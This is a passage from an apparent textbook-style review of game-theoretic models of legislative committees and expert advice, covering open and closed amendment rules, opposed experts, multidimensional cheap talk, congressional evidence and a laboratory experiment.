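The case for a closed rule also depends on the kind of expertise the floor needs. In the budget problem, the floor can use the committee's knowledge to choose any budget. But some work, such as careful drafting that an amendment would spoil, improves only one particular bill. Suppose everyone knows the right figure is 0.40, the committee wants 0.50 and the status quo is 0.7. Under a closed rule, the floor will pass even a poorly drafted bill for 0.50. Under an open rule, it will change the budget to 0.40 unless the drafting is worth more than 0.01 to it, so the committee has more reason to work hard.

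### Committees as go-betweens

If a biased committee hides information, the floor could instead appoint members who share the floor's preferences. Gilligan and Krehbiel's model doesn't explain why the floor would ever choose a biased committee. Ambrus, Azevedo and colleagues suggest it might do so because the committee may have to get its information from a lobbyist, who will be more open with a committee that wants what the lobbyist wants.

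In their model, only the lobbyist knows the right figure. The floor chooses the committee's bias as well as the rule. The lobbyist talks to the committee, which then sends a bill to the floor. They assume the status quo is so bad that the floor always passes the bill under a closed rule.

Suppose the lobbyist wants 0.1 more than the right figure. If the committee has the same preferences as the floor, the floor's loss is 0.0308, as with cheap talk. If the committee shares the lobbyist's preferences, the lobbyist tells it everything, and the floor's loss is 0.0100, as under full delegation. The floor is therefore better off with a committee that shares the lobbyist's preferences, as long as the floor gives up the right to amend.

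This remains the best arrangement until the lobbyist's bias reaches 1/6. If the bias is between 1/6 and about 0.32, the floor should still use a closed rule but choose a committee whose preferences lie between the floor's and the lobbyist's, like the intermediary to whom Dessein's decision-maker delegates.

If the lobbyist's bias is between about 0.32 and 0.5, the floor should keep its right to amend and appoint a committee that leans against the lobbyist. For example, a lobbyist with a bias of 0.4 would tell an unbiased committee nothing useful. If the committee instead wants a figure 0.067 lower than the floor does, the lobbyist reveals whether the right figure is below or above 0.067. The committee recommends 0.40 after a low report, and after a high report it recommends 0.533 about four-fifths of the time and 0.40 otherwise.

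The committee is willing to randomize because, after a high report, it wants 0.467, which is halfway between the two recommendations. The floor accepts a recommendation of 0.40 because it sometimes follows a high report. The noise makes a low report acceptable to the lobbyist, as the mediator's random recommendations do, but here it comes from a committee with its own interests.

The floor's loss falls only from 0.0833 to 0.0800. Even at the most favourable bias in this range, it falls by only about 13 percent. Ambrus, Azevedo and colleagues note that a little uncertainty about the committee's bias can replace deliberate randomization, which makes the arrangement more plausible but no more valuable. Appointing a sympathetic committee matters much more when the lobbyist's bias is small.

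The floor has limited choice over who sits on a standing committee, because membership changes slowly and each committee handles many bills. When the floor can't change the committee, a closed rule helps only if the committee leans the same way as the lobbyist and neither is too biased.

### Are congressional committees unusual?

Another explanation for biased committees and restrictive rules has little to do with information. According to the *distributive* theory, committees let members secure benefits for their own constituents. Members from farming districts, for example, might join the agriculture committee and use a closed rule to stop the floor from cutting farm subsidies. If this is the main purpose of committees, many of them should be *preference outliers*, with members whose views differ markedly from those of the chamber.

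In *Are Congressional Committees Composed of Preference Outliers?*, Krehbiel (1990) tested this with interest groups' ratings of members from 1979 to 1986. With a few exceptions, he couldn't reject the hypothesis that a committee and the chamber had the same preferences. *The Committee Outlier Debate*, a review of this research, also found isolated outliers but no general pattern. It attributes the much stronger results that Barry Weingast and William Marshall reported in 1988 to mistakes in carrying out their tests.

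Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal likewise found that most committees in most Congresses were not outliers. But they also found that Democratic members of some House committees became much less representative of their party after the Congress of 1953–54. The change was concentrated in four committees: Agriculture, Armed Services, Veterans' Affairs, and Education and Labor. At least some of these handle programmes with obvious local or group benefits, as the distributive theory would suggest.

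In *The Committee Assignment Process and the Conditional Nature of Committee Bias*, Hall and Grofman (1990) set out conditions under which a committee can be expected to be unrepresentative, and reject general claims that committees are or are not outliers. They also argue that floor votes, the most widely used data, are the wrong evidence for testing whether a committee is unrepresentative.

In the closed-rule model, when the committee proposes 0.40 and the right figure is 0.30, the committee and the floor both vote for the bill, although they want different budgets. A researcher who saw only the votes would conclude that they had the same preferences, so deference to specialists can make a biased committee look representative.

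Failing to find a difference also doesn't show that there is none. In the budget problem, a bias of 0.1 already limits the committee to two credible messages under an open rule. A difference too small for a statistical test to detect could still prevent a lot of communication.

### When the House restricts amendments

Gilligan and Krehbiel looked for support in the history of the House. From 1883, a simple majority could adopt a special order, a resolution that sets the terms for considering a particular bill. By the end of the century, some special orders banned amendments entirely. Industry, cities and national markets were growing quickly, and members introduced 81,060 bills between 1891 and 1901, up from 37,409 between 1871 and 1881. Gilligan and Krehbiel argue that uncertainty about new policies made expertise, and therefore the closed rule, more valuable.

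The timing fits, but a House with twice as many bills also has reason to limit debate to save time. The party system was changing too. Gilligan and Krehbiel say they largely left parties out because the effects of parties are hard to separate from those of restrictive rules.

Their later examples have the same weakness. For 42 years, the House gave closed rules to tax bills from its Ways and Means Committee. It stopped in the mid-1970s, after the committee became larger, more liberal and less experienced. Gilligan and Krehbiel suggest that the closed rule had been a reward for good work, and that the House withdrew it when the work got worse. But House Democrats had also just reformed the chamber's procedures, giving party leaders firm control of the Rules Committee.

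The House also changed its approach to energy policy in the 1970s, after several sessions had ended without a national energy law. It created a special committee with its own staff and a more moderate membership than many of the committees that already dealt with energy. It then allowed only amendments that the special committee offered, and the legislation passed. The model predicts that each of these changes would help, but the House made them together, so we can't tell from this episode how much the restriction on amendments contributed.

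Restrictive rules became much more common over the next decade. Stanley Bach and Steven Smith found that 15.7 percent of special rules limited amendments in the Congress of 1975–76. The share rose to 28.8 percent in 1981–82 and 44.6 percent in 1985–86. The party theory offers a natural explanation, since leaders who control the Rules Committee can use it to block amendments that would divide their party. An informational explanation would need evidence that the House's need for expertise, or its relationship with its committees, changed just as quickly.

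In the 1990s, Douglas Dion and John Huber found that more biased committees were more likely to get closed rules, while Krehbiel found the opposite. Krehbiel's finding matches the original informational model, in which a closed rule is less attractive when the committee is more biased. But Krishna and Morgan's correction makes that prediction less certain. In the examples above, the closed rule reduces the floor's loss by 0.0155 when the bias is 0.1 and by 0.0245 when it is 0.2. And if a committee is a go-between, knowing its bias is little help in choosing the best rule without also knowing the lobbyist's bias. Neither finding is therefore enough to choose between the theories.

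### A test with recorded votes

Ambrus, Sándor and You (2012), in *Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation*, tested the go-between model on 541 House votes on the passage of bills from 2001 to 2011. They couldn't observe which lobbyists were involved, so they used each bill's sponsor (the member who introduced it) as a proxy. Sponsors and interest groups often work together towards the same goals.

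They measured members' positions using Poole and Rosenthal's scores, which are derived from voting records and run from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). They used the chair's position to represent the committee's and the majority leader's position to represent the floor's, so a sponsor's bias was the distance between the sponsor's position and the majority leader's.

The model predicts fewer closed rules when the sponsor is more biased. In one estimate, the probability of a closed rule fell from more than 90 percent for sponsors near the leader to 60 percent for those about 0.45 away. In a simpler estimate, it fell by about 5 percentage points for each extra 0.1 of distance. However, distance explained less than 4 percent of the variation in the rules. With controls for the committee and the Congress, the effect shrank to 1.4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

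Ambrus, Sándor and You prefer the estimate without these controls, because a committee may receive bills from similar sponsors throughout a Congress. But the relationship also stopped being statistically significant when they used the Speaker's position in place of the floor's, and it almost disappeared when they measured positions with an interest group's ratings. This is weak evidence that the House chooses rules for informational reasons. They also counted several kinds of rules as closed even though those rules allow a few amendments.

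The evidence on the choice of committee is stronger. The House sometimes refers a bill to several committees and makes one primarily responsible. Among 175 such bills, the committee closest to the sponsor got this role 128 times (73 percent). The bills went to slightly more than three committees on average, so a random choice would have produced a match about a third of the time. An increase of 0.1 in the sponsor's bias went with an increase of 0.06 in the committee's, or 0.03 with controls for committee and Congress. This relationship held under the other measures of the floor's position.

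The pattern would appear if the House chose committees that sponsors and lobbyists would trust. But it would also appear without that trust if members with similar views were drawn to the same subjects. Ken Kollman found in 1997 that interest groups tend to lean the same way as the committees in their field, and he gave roughly the second explanation.

Using the majority leader to represent the floor also makes it harder to separate the informational theory from the party theory. In the informational models, the floor is the median member of the whole chamber. The Republican leaders in these data scored about 0.6, to the right of almost every committee chair. A sponsor who seems unbiased by this measure agrees with the party leadership, and leaders may protect such a sponsor's bills from amendment whether or not the House learns anything from them.

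### What congressional records leave out

Roll-call studies cover only a small and unusual part of lawmaking. Clinton and Lapinski (2008), in *Laws and Roll Calls in the U.S. Congress, 1891–1994*, found that only 11.9 percent of the bills signed into law in that period received a recorded House vote. A committee might be most influential on bills that the House passes without a recorded vote.

Members may also ignore useful information. Iaryczower and Katz (2015), in *What Does it Take for Congress to Enact Good Policies?*, estimated how far legislators use private information about a bill's quality when they vote. They found that electoral concerns and a member's position in Congress strongly affect whether the member judges a bill on its merits. Uncompetitive House races and low turnover of incumbents make members less likely to do so. A closed rule could encourage a committee to develop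 expertise and still have little effect on the law if members vote for other reasons.

The theories are also compatible, since a committee can gather expertise, benefit its members' constituents and serve the majority party at the same time. In 2001, Tim Groseclose and David King compared the informational, distributive and party theories with a list of well-known facts about Congress. They also considered a fourth theory, that committees act as hurdles that help legislators extract more from lobbyists. None of the four fitted all the facts, and they concluded that several motives had shaped the committee system.

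Better measures of members' positions would help, but researchers still couldn't observe what a committee knew when it wrote its bill, or what it would have learned and proposed under a different rule. The House doesn't assign rules at random, so bills with closed rules may differ from other bills in other ways that affect the outcome. In the laboratory, experimenters can set the state, the biases and the rule, as Battaglini, Lai and colleagues did in their test of committees with two specialists.

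## Hearing experts with opposed biases

A floor that hears from only one specialist committee has nothing to check the committee's report against. If two experts know the same facts, the floor can compare their reports. An expert who exaggerates then risks contradicting the other, and whether exaggerating helps the expert depends on how the floor responds when the reports conflict.

Suppose two experts know the right budget. The spender wants 0.1 more than that, and the saver wants 0.1 less. They report to the floor at the same time, under an open rule. If the right budget is 0.40, the spender wants 0.50 and the saver wants 0.30. Any budget other than 0.40 makes one of them worse off, so no single lie would benefit both. Each would have to lie alone, and the floor would then hear two different figures.

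The floor can't tell which expert lied. To keep both honest, it needs a response to disagreement that either of them would regret causing.

### Ignoring experts who disagree

In their 1989 sequel, Gilligan and Krehbiel gave the floor a simple response. If the reports match, the floor believes them. If they differ, it learns nothing from either and sets 0.5, its best choice without advice.

If the right figure is 0.20, both experts tell the truth. The spender wants 0.30, which is closer to 0.20 than to the 0.5 that a disagreement would produce, and the saver wants 0.10, which is even farther from 0.5. But if the right figure is 0.40, the spender wants 0.50 and can get exactly that by contradicting the saver. The spender gains from a disagreement whenever the right figure is between 0.3 and 0.5, and the saver gains whenever it is between 0.5 and 0.7.

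The floor therefore learns the exact figure if it is below 0.3 or above 0.7, and otherwise sets 0.5. With biases of b and −b, the hidden range extends 2b on either side of the middle, and the floor's average loss is 16b³/3. When b = 0.1, the loss is 0.0053, about a sixth of the 0.0308 the floor loses with one expert.

The experts also benefit. Each has an average loss of 0.0153, compared with 0.0408 for an expert who advises alone, so on average the spender should welcome an opponent. The benefit shrinks quickly as the biases grow. When they reach 0.25, the hidden range covers every figure, so the two experts together tell the floor nothing.

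### Making the response fit the reports

In 2001, Krishna and Morgan showed that the floor can learn everything if it chooses its response to suit the two reports.

Suppose the spender reports 0.50 and the saver reports 0.40. The right figure may be 0.40, in which case the spender lied, or 0.50, in which case the saver lied. Choosing the midpoint, 0.45, would reward either lie. For instance, a spender who knows that the right figure is 0.40 wants 0.50, so he prefers 0.45 to 0.40.

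To deter both lies, the floor must set the budget at 0.60 or higher, or at 0.30 or lower. If it sets 0.70, a spender who lied when the figure was 0.40 ends up 0.2 away from the budget they wanted, and a saver who lied when the figure was 0.50 ends up 0.3 away. If either had told the truth, they would have been only 0.1 away.

An appendix to *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* gives the general conditions. With biases of 0.1, the floor's budget must be either at or below the saver's report or at least 0.2 above it, because anything in between would reward a lying spender. Likewise, the budget must be either at or above the spender's report or at least 0.2 below it. If the spender reports 0.90 and the saver 0.40, a budget of 0.65 meets both conditions. If the spender reports less than the saver, any budget between the two reports meets them.

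If the biases are no larger than 0.25, the floor can always find a budget between 0 and 1 that keeps either expert from gaining by lying while the other tells the truth. The floor's loss is then zero.

### Would the floor carry out the threat?

Under an open rule, the floor will set 0.70 after hearing 0.50 and 0.40 only if it believes the right figure is about 0.70. Bayesian updating doesn't rule out this belief, because the experts never disagree in this equilibrium and the floor therefore has no basis for interpreting a disagreement. The usual definition of equilibrium allows any belief in that case.

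Krehbiel objected in 2001 that this kind of signalling was much less plausible than the kind in the earlier models. The example partly supports this objection. If one expert lied, the right figure is 0.40 or 0.50, and the floor has no obvious reason to spend 0.70. The response is also far too sensitive to small disagreements. If the reports were 0.501 and 0.500, the floor would still have to set at least 0.70 or at most about 0.30.

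Gilligan and Krehbiel's floor can overreact too. If it hears 0.10 and 0.11, it sets 0.5. But in their equilibrium, the experts can disagree whenever the true figure is between 0.3 and 0.7, so a floor that hears them disagree has good reason to expect a figure in the middle.

Experts in these models know the right figure exactly. In *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999), full revelation through simultaneous reports stops being an equilibrium if the experts' information is even slightly noisy. Two honest experts would then almost never report identical figures, so the decision-maker would keep punishing them for small mistakes. If the decision-maker ignored small gaps, each expert would have a reason to shade the report by as much as was allowed.

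### The closed rule and the compromise bill

Suppose the closed rule applies, the spender writes the bill, and the saver gives a speech about it. The status quo is again 0.5. The floor can no longer tailor its response to a disagreement, because it must choose between the bill and 0.5.

In Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium, the floor accepts a bill that sets spending above the right figure. It passes the spender's bill if the saver names a figure exactly 0.1 lower, and otherwise keeps the status quo of 0.5. If the right figure is 0.20, the spender proposes 0.30. The saver wants 0.10 but prefers 0.30 to the status quo, so the saver supports the bill by naming 0.20.

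The spender has to settle for less when the saver finds the status quo attractive. If the right figure is 0.70, the spender wants 0.80 and the saver wants 0.60. The saver would block a bill for 0.80, because the status quo of 0.5 is closer to 0.60. The spender therefore proposes a *compromise bill* of 0.70, which is as far from 0.60 as the status quo is, and the saver lets it through.

Krishna and Morgan's floor is stricter, passing the bill only if the saver names the same figure. If the right figure is 0.20, a bill for 0.30 would now fail and leave the spender with 0.5, so the spender proposes 0.20.

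This equilibrium has compromise bills on both sides of the status quo of 0.5. If the right figure is 0.65, the saver would block an honest bill, so the spender proposes 0.60. If the right figure is 0.35, the spender would prefer the status quo to an honest bill, so the compromise is 0.40, which the spender likes exactly as much as 0.5.

| Right figure | Final budget in Gilligan and Krehbiel | Final budget in Krishna and Morgan |
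|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Right figure plus 0.1 | Right figure |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | Right figure plus 0.1 | Compromise, rising from 0.3 to 0.5 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | Compromise, rising from 0.5 to 0.7 | Compromise, rising from 0.5 to 0.7 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | Compromise, rising from 0.7 to 0.9 | Right figure |
| Above 0.8 | Right figure plus 0.1 | Right figure |

The stricter convention is better for the floor, but the floor seems to have little reason to enforce it. Suppose the bill is for 0.30 and the saver says 0.20. Whichever number is right, 0.30 is closer to it than 0.5 is. The floor would reject the bill only if it disregarded both experts.

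### Which rule serves the floor better

The two papers give different answers. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibria with a bias of 0.1, the closed rule cuts the informational loss from 0.0053 to 0.0037, but it also lets the spender raise the budget by 0.06 on average, which adds a distributional loss of 0.0036. The floor is therefore better off with the open rule. So is the saver, whose average loss is 0.0153 under the open rule and 0.0293 under the closed rule. By their formulas, the closed rule becomes better for the floor once the bias exceeds 0.125, because too much information is then lost under the open rule.

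Krishna and Morgan predict that the open rule is better for any bias up to 0.25. An equilibrium under the open rule can reveal everything, but none under the closed rule can. They found that a *modified rule* can also be fully efficient. Under this rule, both experts propose bills, and the floor chooses among the two bills and the status quo.

| Floor's average loss | Bias of 0.1 | Bias of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
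| One expert, open rule | 0.0308 | 0.0608 |
| Gilligan and Krehbiel, open rule | 0.0053 | 0.0427 |
| Gilligan and Krehbiel, closed rule | 0.0073 | about 0.02 |
| Krishna and Morgan, open rule | 0 | 0 |
| Krishna and Morgan, closed rule | 0.0013 | 0.0107 |

In every case, the floor does better with two opposed experts than with one expert under an open rule. The choice between the rules depends on how the floor interprets disagreement between the experts, and the theory does not determine that interpretation.

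Krehbiel argued that the record of Congress favours Gilligan and Krehbiel's earlier model, because studies had found more restrictive rules for committees with more diverse members. In Krishna and Morgan's model, the floor would have no informational reason to restrict amendments to such a committee's bills. But party leaders might restrict amendments for reasons unrelated to information, so this evidence counts more against Krishna and Morgan's prediction than for Gilligan and Krehbiel's.

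### Consulting experts in turn

Experts at a hearing or in a debate usually speak one after another. In *A Model of Expertise*, the second expert hears the first before speaking, which makes it much harder to learn from two experts who lean the same way.

Suppose both experts want a budget larger than the right figure. If they report at the same time, the committee can learn the right figure by always believing the lower report. An expert who alone reports a higher figure changes nothing, because the committee uses the other report, and one who reports a lower figure gets a smaller budget. But if they speak in turn, the first can exaggerate slightly, and the second will willingly repeat the inflated figure.

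Krishna and Morgan give an example of two experts with biases of 0.025 and 0.111. If the committee consults only the less biased expert, it learns which of four intervals contains the figure, and its loss is 0.0083. If it consults only the more biased expert, it learns just whether the figure is above 0.278, and its loss is 0.0332. If it consulted both and neither knew about the other, it could combine their reports and cut its loss slightly, to 0.0081.

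When the experts do know about each other, the committee's loss is at least 0.0247 in an equilibrium that uses both of them. There are again four intervals, but the boundaries move from 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to 0.014, 0.128 and 0.342. The more biased expert reports the highest boundary, and does so honestly only if the interval above it is 0.444 longer than the one below. This pushes all the boundaries down and leaves everything above 0.342 in a single interval.

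If both experts lean the same way, the committee would do better to listen only to the less biased one. Krishna and Morgan proved that adding a second expert who is at least as biased in the same direction never improves the most informative equilibrium. Their proof covers equilibria in which a higher figure never leads to a lower budget, and it assumes that both experts have the same information. In practice, the more biased expert may have separate evidence, which could make a second opinion worthwhile.

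### Letting an opponent object

Opposed experts can still discipline each other when they speak in turn. Suppose the saver speaks first and the spender may then object. The committee accepts the saver's figure unless the spender asks for at least 0.2 more, in which case it adopts the spender's figure.

If the right figure is 0.40 and the saver says so, the spender gains nothing by objecting. The spender wants 0.50, and the smallest budget that an objection can produce is 0.60, which is no closer to 0.50 than 0.40 is. If the saver instead says 0.35, the spender can object and get 0.55, which is only 0.05 more than the spender wants. The saver's lie would then raise the budget from 0.40 to 0.55, so the saver does better by telling the truth.

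The threat of an objection stops working when the right figure is above 0.8, because the objecting expert would have to call for a budget above 1, which the committee would never set. The committee then learns only that the figure is above 0.8 and sets 0.9. Its average loss across the whole range is 0.0007.

This argument does not depend on the saver's bias, so even an extremely biased saver can be useful if a more moderate spender speaks second. Suppose the saver wants 0.5 less than the right figure and the spender wants 1/3 more. Neither expert alone would tell the committee anything useful, and the committee still learns nothing if the saver speaks second. If the spender speaks second, the committee learns the right figure whenever it is below 1/3, and its loss falls from 0.0833 to 0.0247.

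If both biases are 0.5 or more, the committee learns nothing, whichever expert it hears first. Krishna and Morgan call this the *crossfire effect*, after an American television programme that set committed partisans against each other.

Letting experts reply to each other can remove the gap at the top. In the published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan report that experts with opposed biases may reveal everything they know in a longer debate with rebuttals.

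In the budget problem, the saver could begin by naming the figure if it is 0.5 or less. The spender could then object only by asking for at least 0.2 more, as before. If the figure is higher than 0.5, the saver would say only that it is, and the spender would name it. The saver could then object only by asking for at least 0.2 less. The committee can now threaten to set a low budget if the spender exaggerates, since a figure near the top of the range leaves plenty of room below it. The committee therefore learns the figure in every case. As with simultaneous reports, though, this depends on how the committee would respond to objections it never hears.

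### Asking about several issues

When a decision involves more than one issue, the committee may not need threats. Battaglini (2002) proved in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that two or more experts can generally reveal everything, however large the conflict of interest. The committee asks each expert about the part of the decision on which that expert's interests match the committee's.

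Suppose a committee must set budgets for roads and schools, and the right figures are 0.50 and 0.30. The mayor wants 0.1 more than the right figure for each. The engineer wants 0.1 more than the right figure for roads and the right figure for schools. The committee asks the mayor how much roads need and the engineer how much roads and schools need in total. It gives roads the mayor's figure and schools the rest of the engineer's total.

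The committee can ask the mayor about roads, even though the mayor wants too much for them, because any extra money for roads now comes out of the schools budget. The mayor therefore faces the same trade-off as the expert who spoke publicly to the city and the county. If the mayor overstates the figure for roads by t, the mayor's loss is 0.02 + 2t², which is smallest when t is 0. If the engineer overstates the total by t, all the extra money goes to schools, where the engineer doesn't want it, and the engineer's loss rises from 0.01 to 0.01 + t². Both therefore tell the truth, and the committee gets both budgets exactly right.

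The size of the biases makes no difference. If the mayor wanted 3 too much for each budget, the mayor's loss from overstating by t would be 18 + 2t², which is still smallest when t is zero. On a graph with one budget on each axis, each expert's report can move the decision only at right angles to the direction that expert wants to move it.

A single expert with equal biases could credibly rank two departments but not reveal their total. Here the second expert supplies the total, which requires the two experts to be biased in different directions. An earlier version of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* states that, with squared-error losses and simultaneous reports, it is enough for the experts' ideal points to be linearly independent. With two issues, this means that their biases don't lie along the same line. If the engineer also wanted to overspend by the same amount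 on roads and schools, the committee could trust both experts on how to divide the money but neither on how much to spend.

### When the possible figures are limited

Battaglini's scheme needs no rule for disagreements if the budgets can take any value, because any two answers then give the committee a pair of budgets. But if budgets can't be negative, some pairs of answers are incompatible. For example, if the engineer reports a total of 0.20 and the mayor says that roads need 0.50, the budget for schools would be −0.30.

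Miura (2012), in *Strategic Communication Games*, reports that Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi raised this objection in 2008. They showed that Battaglini's result depends on placing no limits on the possible states, and found the exact condition under which full revelation is possible for any given set of states.

An example with extreme biases shows what can go wrong. Suppose the road and school budgets must each be between 0 and 1. The mayor wants 3 too much for each, and the engineer wants 3 too much for roads and 3 too little for schools. The mayor reports 0.1 for roads and 0.7 for schools, while the engineer reports 0.1 for each.

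If the engineer is telling the truth, the committee must keep the total to about 0.2, or the mayor will gain from lying. If the mayor is telling the truth, the committee must give schools about 0.6 more than roads, or the engineer will gain from lying. Doing both would require a negative budget for roads. Asking different questions wouldn't help, because the committee still couldn't punish both possible liars.

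If the biases in this example were 0.1 instead of 3, the committee could respond by setting 1 for roads and nothing for schools, and whichever expert had lied would regret it. The limits therefore matter most when the experts are very biased, which is also when Battaglini's result seemed most surprising.

### When experts can adjust to each other

The scheme also depends on the experts reporting simultaneously. Suppose the engineer, who again wants 0.1 too much for roads and the right amount for schools, hears the mayor first. The mayor says that roads need 0.60, when they actually need 0.50. The engineer wants the extra money for roads but doesn't want it taken from schools, so he or she reports a total of 0.90 instead of the true 0.80. The mayor and the engineer both gain, and the committee spends 0.1 too much on roads.

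Miura found that two experts who speak in turn about two issues can reveal everything if, and only if, their biases are opposed. This result assumes no limits on the possible figures. Even then, the committee has to respond to disagreement more carefully than it would with one issue, because opposed experts can find compromises that leave it worse off. In Miura's example, two experts who disagree about the total tax on alcohol might both accept a wine tax that is too low and a whiskey tax that is too high. They could not make this kind of bargain if the committee were setting a single tax.

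### When the experts make mistakes

Battaglini's scheme withstands honest errors better than a system of threats does. Suppose each expert's estimates of the right figures for roads and schools have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the figures can take any value and the committee has no prior idea of the right ones, the mayor and the engineer still do best by reporting honestly.

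However, the scheme uses their information poorly. The average squared error is 0.01 for roads and 0.03 for schools, because the schools budget combines the mayor's error about roads with the engineer's errors about both. If the committee could trust both experts on everything, it could average their estimates and cut the error to 0.005 for each budget, but the mayor would then have a reason to exaggerate the total.

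Errors are harder to handle when the figures are limited. Suppose roads need 0.50 and schools need nothing. The mayor might honestly report 0.51 for roads and the engineer a total of 0.49. Roads can't need more than the total, so a committee that took this combination as proof of lying would punish two honest experts.

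## A laboratory test of the committee rules

Battaglini, Lai, Lim and Wang ran a laboratory experiment to find out how a floor responds when two opposed experts disagree, and whether the open or closed rule then serves it better. Their experiment, reported in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (2019), was the first to compare the two rules directly.

The main part of the experiment involved 320 undergraduates at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The state was a number from 0 to 100, and the experts had a bias of 10 or 20, which corresponds to 0.1 or 0.2 in the budget problem. Each student took part in one of three arrangements: an open rule with two opposed experts, a closed rule with two opposed experts, or an open rule with one expert.

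### A round of the experiment

In the two-expert arrangements, each group had two experts, Members A and B, and a Member C who represented the floor. Students kept the same role for 30 rounds, but the computer reshuffled the groups after every round.

Suppose the bias was 20 and the computer drew the number 40. A and B each saw a line on the screen with a green ball at 40. Each also saw a blue ball at the decision they wanted, which was 60 for A and 20 for B. Each then clicked on the line to report a number to C. The instructions said that they didn't have to tell the truth. C saw the two reports on a similar line and clicked to choose a decision. Everyone then learned the true number, the reports, the decision and their own earnings.

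Under the closed rule, Member A proposed a number as a bill, and Member B sent a number as a speech about the true number. Member C could only accept the bill or keep the status quo of 50. The one-expert arrangement had no Member B.

Students started each round with 100 points and lost the squared distance between the decision and the one they wanted, divided by 50, so they lost 2 points for a miss of 10 and 18 points for a miss of 30. The average student earned about HK$123 (US$16), including HK$40 for showing up.

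### How the predictions fared

The table shows the decision-makers' average payoffs, which are their average squared errors with a minus sign. A perfect score is 0, and choosing 50 every time would give about −833. Dropping the minus sign and dividing by 10,000 gives the loss in the budget problem. Where a cell has two predictions, the first comes from Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium and the second from Krishna and Morgan's.

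| Arrangement | Bias 10: observed | Bias 10: predicted | Bias 20: observed | Bias 20: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open rule, two experts | −94 | −53 or 0 | −307 | −427 or 0 |
| Closed rule, two experts | −131 | −73 or −13 | −368 | about −200 or −107 |
| Open rule, one expert | −134 | −308 | −383 | −608 |

Students in the same session influenced one another, so the researchers compared whole sessions (or, with one expert, separate pools of ten students). They had only four sessions or pools for each arrangement and bias. Even if all four under one arrangement did better than all four under another, a result like that would occur by chance one time in 70 (p = 0.014). A test this small can easily miss a real difference.

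The clearest result is that decision-makers learned less from more biased experts. Under both rules, they learned less in every session with a bias of 20 than in any session with a bias of 10. This counts against Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium for the open rule, in which the floor learns everything at either bias.

The open rule also distorted outcomes less, as Gilligan and Krehbiel predicted. At a bias of 10, the distributional loss was 1 under the open rule and 44 under the closed rule. At a bias of 20, the losses were 7 and 42. Both differences are statistically significant. The closed-rule loss of 44 at a bias of 10 means that decisions were between 6 and 7 points too high on average, close to the 6 points that Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium implies at that bias. Proposers asked for almost exactly what they wanted in 70 percent of rounds at a bias of 10 and 53 percent at a bias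 of 20. They proposed what the decision-maker wanted about 3 percent of the time.

The closed rule was supposed to make up for this distortion by conveying more information, but in the main experiment it didn't. At a bias of 10, the informational loss was 87 under the closed rule and 93 under the open rule. At a bias of 20, it was 326 under the closed rule and 301 under the open rule. Neither difference is significant. Decision-makers therefore did better overall under the open rule, although this advantage wasn't significant at the 5 percent level at either the lower bias (p = 0.057) or the higher one (p = 0.17).

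This result may depend on the main experiment's requirement that the second expert, B, name a single number. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, that expert names a range. The researchers ran extra sessions in which B could do the same. At a bias of 10, the informational loss under the closed rule fell to 47, significantly below the open rule's 93. The decision-makers' payoff rose to −75, but this was not significantly better than −94. At a bias of 20, allowing ranges made little difference.

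The last prediction was that two opposed experts would be better than one. Average payoffs were higher with two experts in every comparison, but none of these differences was significant in the main experiment. One reason is that single experts, as in earlier experiments, revealed much more than the theory predicts, leaving less for a second expert to add. At a bias of 10, Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium implies that a second expert cuts the loss under the open rule by 83 percent, but the actual cut was 30 percent.

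When the same students stayed together for all 30 rounds, two experts did significantly better than one at a bias of 10. The payoff under the open rule was −46 with two experts and −111 with one (p = 0.044). At a bias of 20, the payoffs were −285 and −501, but results varied so much between groups that the difference was not significant. A second expert probably helps, but much less than the theory predicts when biases are small.

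### When the reports conflict

Under the open rule, A's report was above the true number and B's was below it in more than 95 percent of rounds. The gap between the reports averaged 48 at a bias of 10 and 75 at a bias of 20. If the experts had asked for what they wanted, the gap would have been at most 20 and 40, respectively.

Such large exaggerations make sense if the decision-maker averages the two reports. Suppose the true number is 20 and A wants 30. If B reports 0, A has to report 60 to bring the average to 30. A decision-maker who understood this would subtract 10 from the average and get the right answer. But when the true number is near the middle, both experts can reach the limits of the scale. A then reports 100, B reports 0, and the decision-maker can't tell which middling number is right. At a bias of 20, experts sometimes sent these extreme reports for true numbers as far apart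 as 20 and 70.

Battaglini, Lai and colleagues propose a *confusion effect*, in which decision-makers who hear two conflicting reports may ignore both and choose 50. Someone who hears only one report tends to follow it, which helps to avoid the worst mistakes even if the report is exaggerated. At a bias of 20, decision-makers with two experts chose a number within half a point of 50 in 10.7 percent of rounds, although the true number was that close to 50 in only 0.5 percent. Those with one expert did so significantly less often. At a bias of 10, the share with two experts was 4 percent, which was not significantly different from the share with one expert.

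In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, the floor responds in the same way, but the experts disagree only when the right figure is near the middle. In the laboratory, they disagreed almost all the time.

"Confusion" may be too strong a word for some of these choices. Someone who hears 0 and 100 and chooses 50 may have ignored both reports, averaged them, or correctly worked out that the true number was somewhere in the middle. Confusion also doesn't seem to explain most of the errors. Even if every choice close to 50 had been made by ignoring the reports, those choices would account for only about 33 of the 94 points of loss at a bias of 10, and about 89 of the 307 at a bias of 20.

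Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium requires a different response, under which either expert would be worse off lying if the other told the truth. The decision-makers' choices met this condition for only about half of the possible true numbers.

Under the closed rule, decision-makers could often decide sensibly without the second expert. If A always asks for 10 too much, the status quo is better than any bill between 50 and 70 and worse than any other. Decision-makers rejected more than half of the bills in that range and accepted nearly every bill below 50, which was sensible given the bill alone.

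### Other contests between experts

Minozzi and Woon (2016) ran an experiment with two experts whose biases were private. Communication gradually broke down as the experts exaggerated more. They seemed to know that they had to exaggerate, but they adjusted too little to their own biases and their opponents' past behaviour. As in the Hong Kong experiment, listeners tended to average the two reports.

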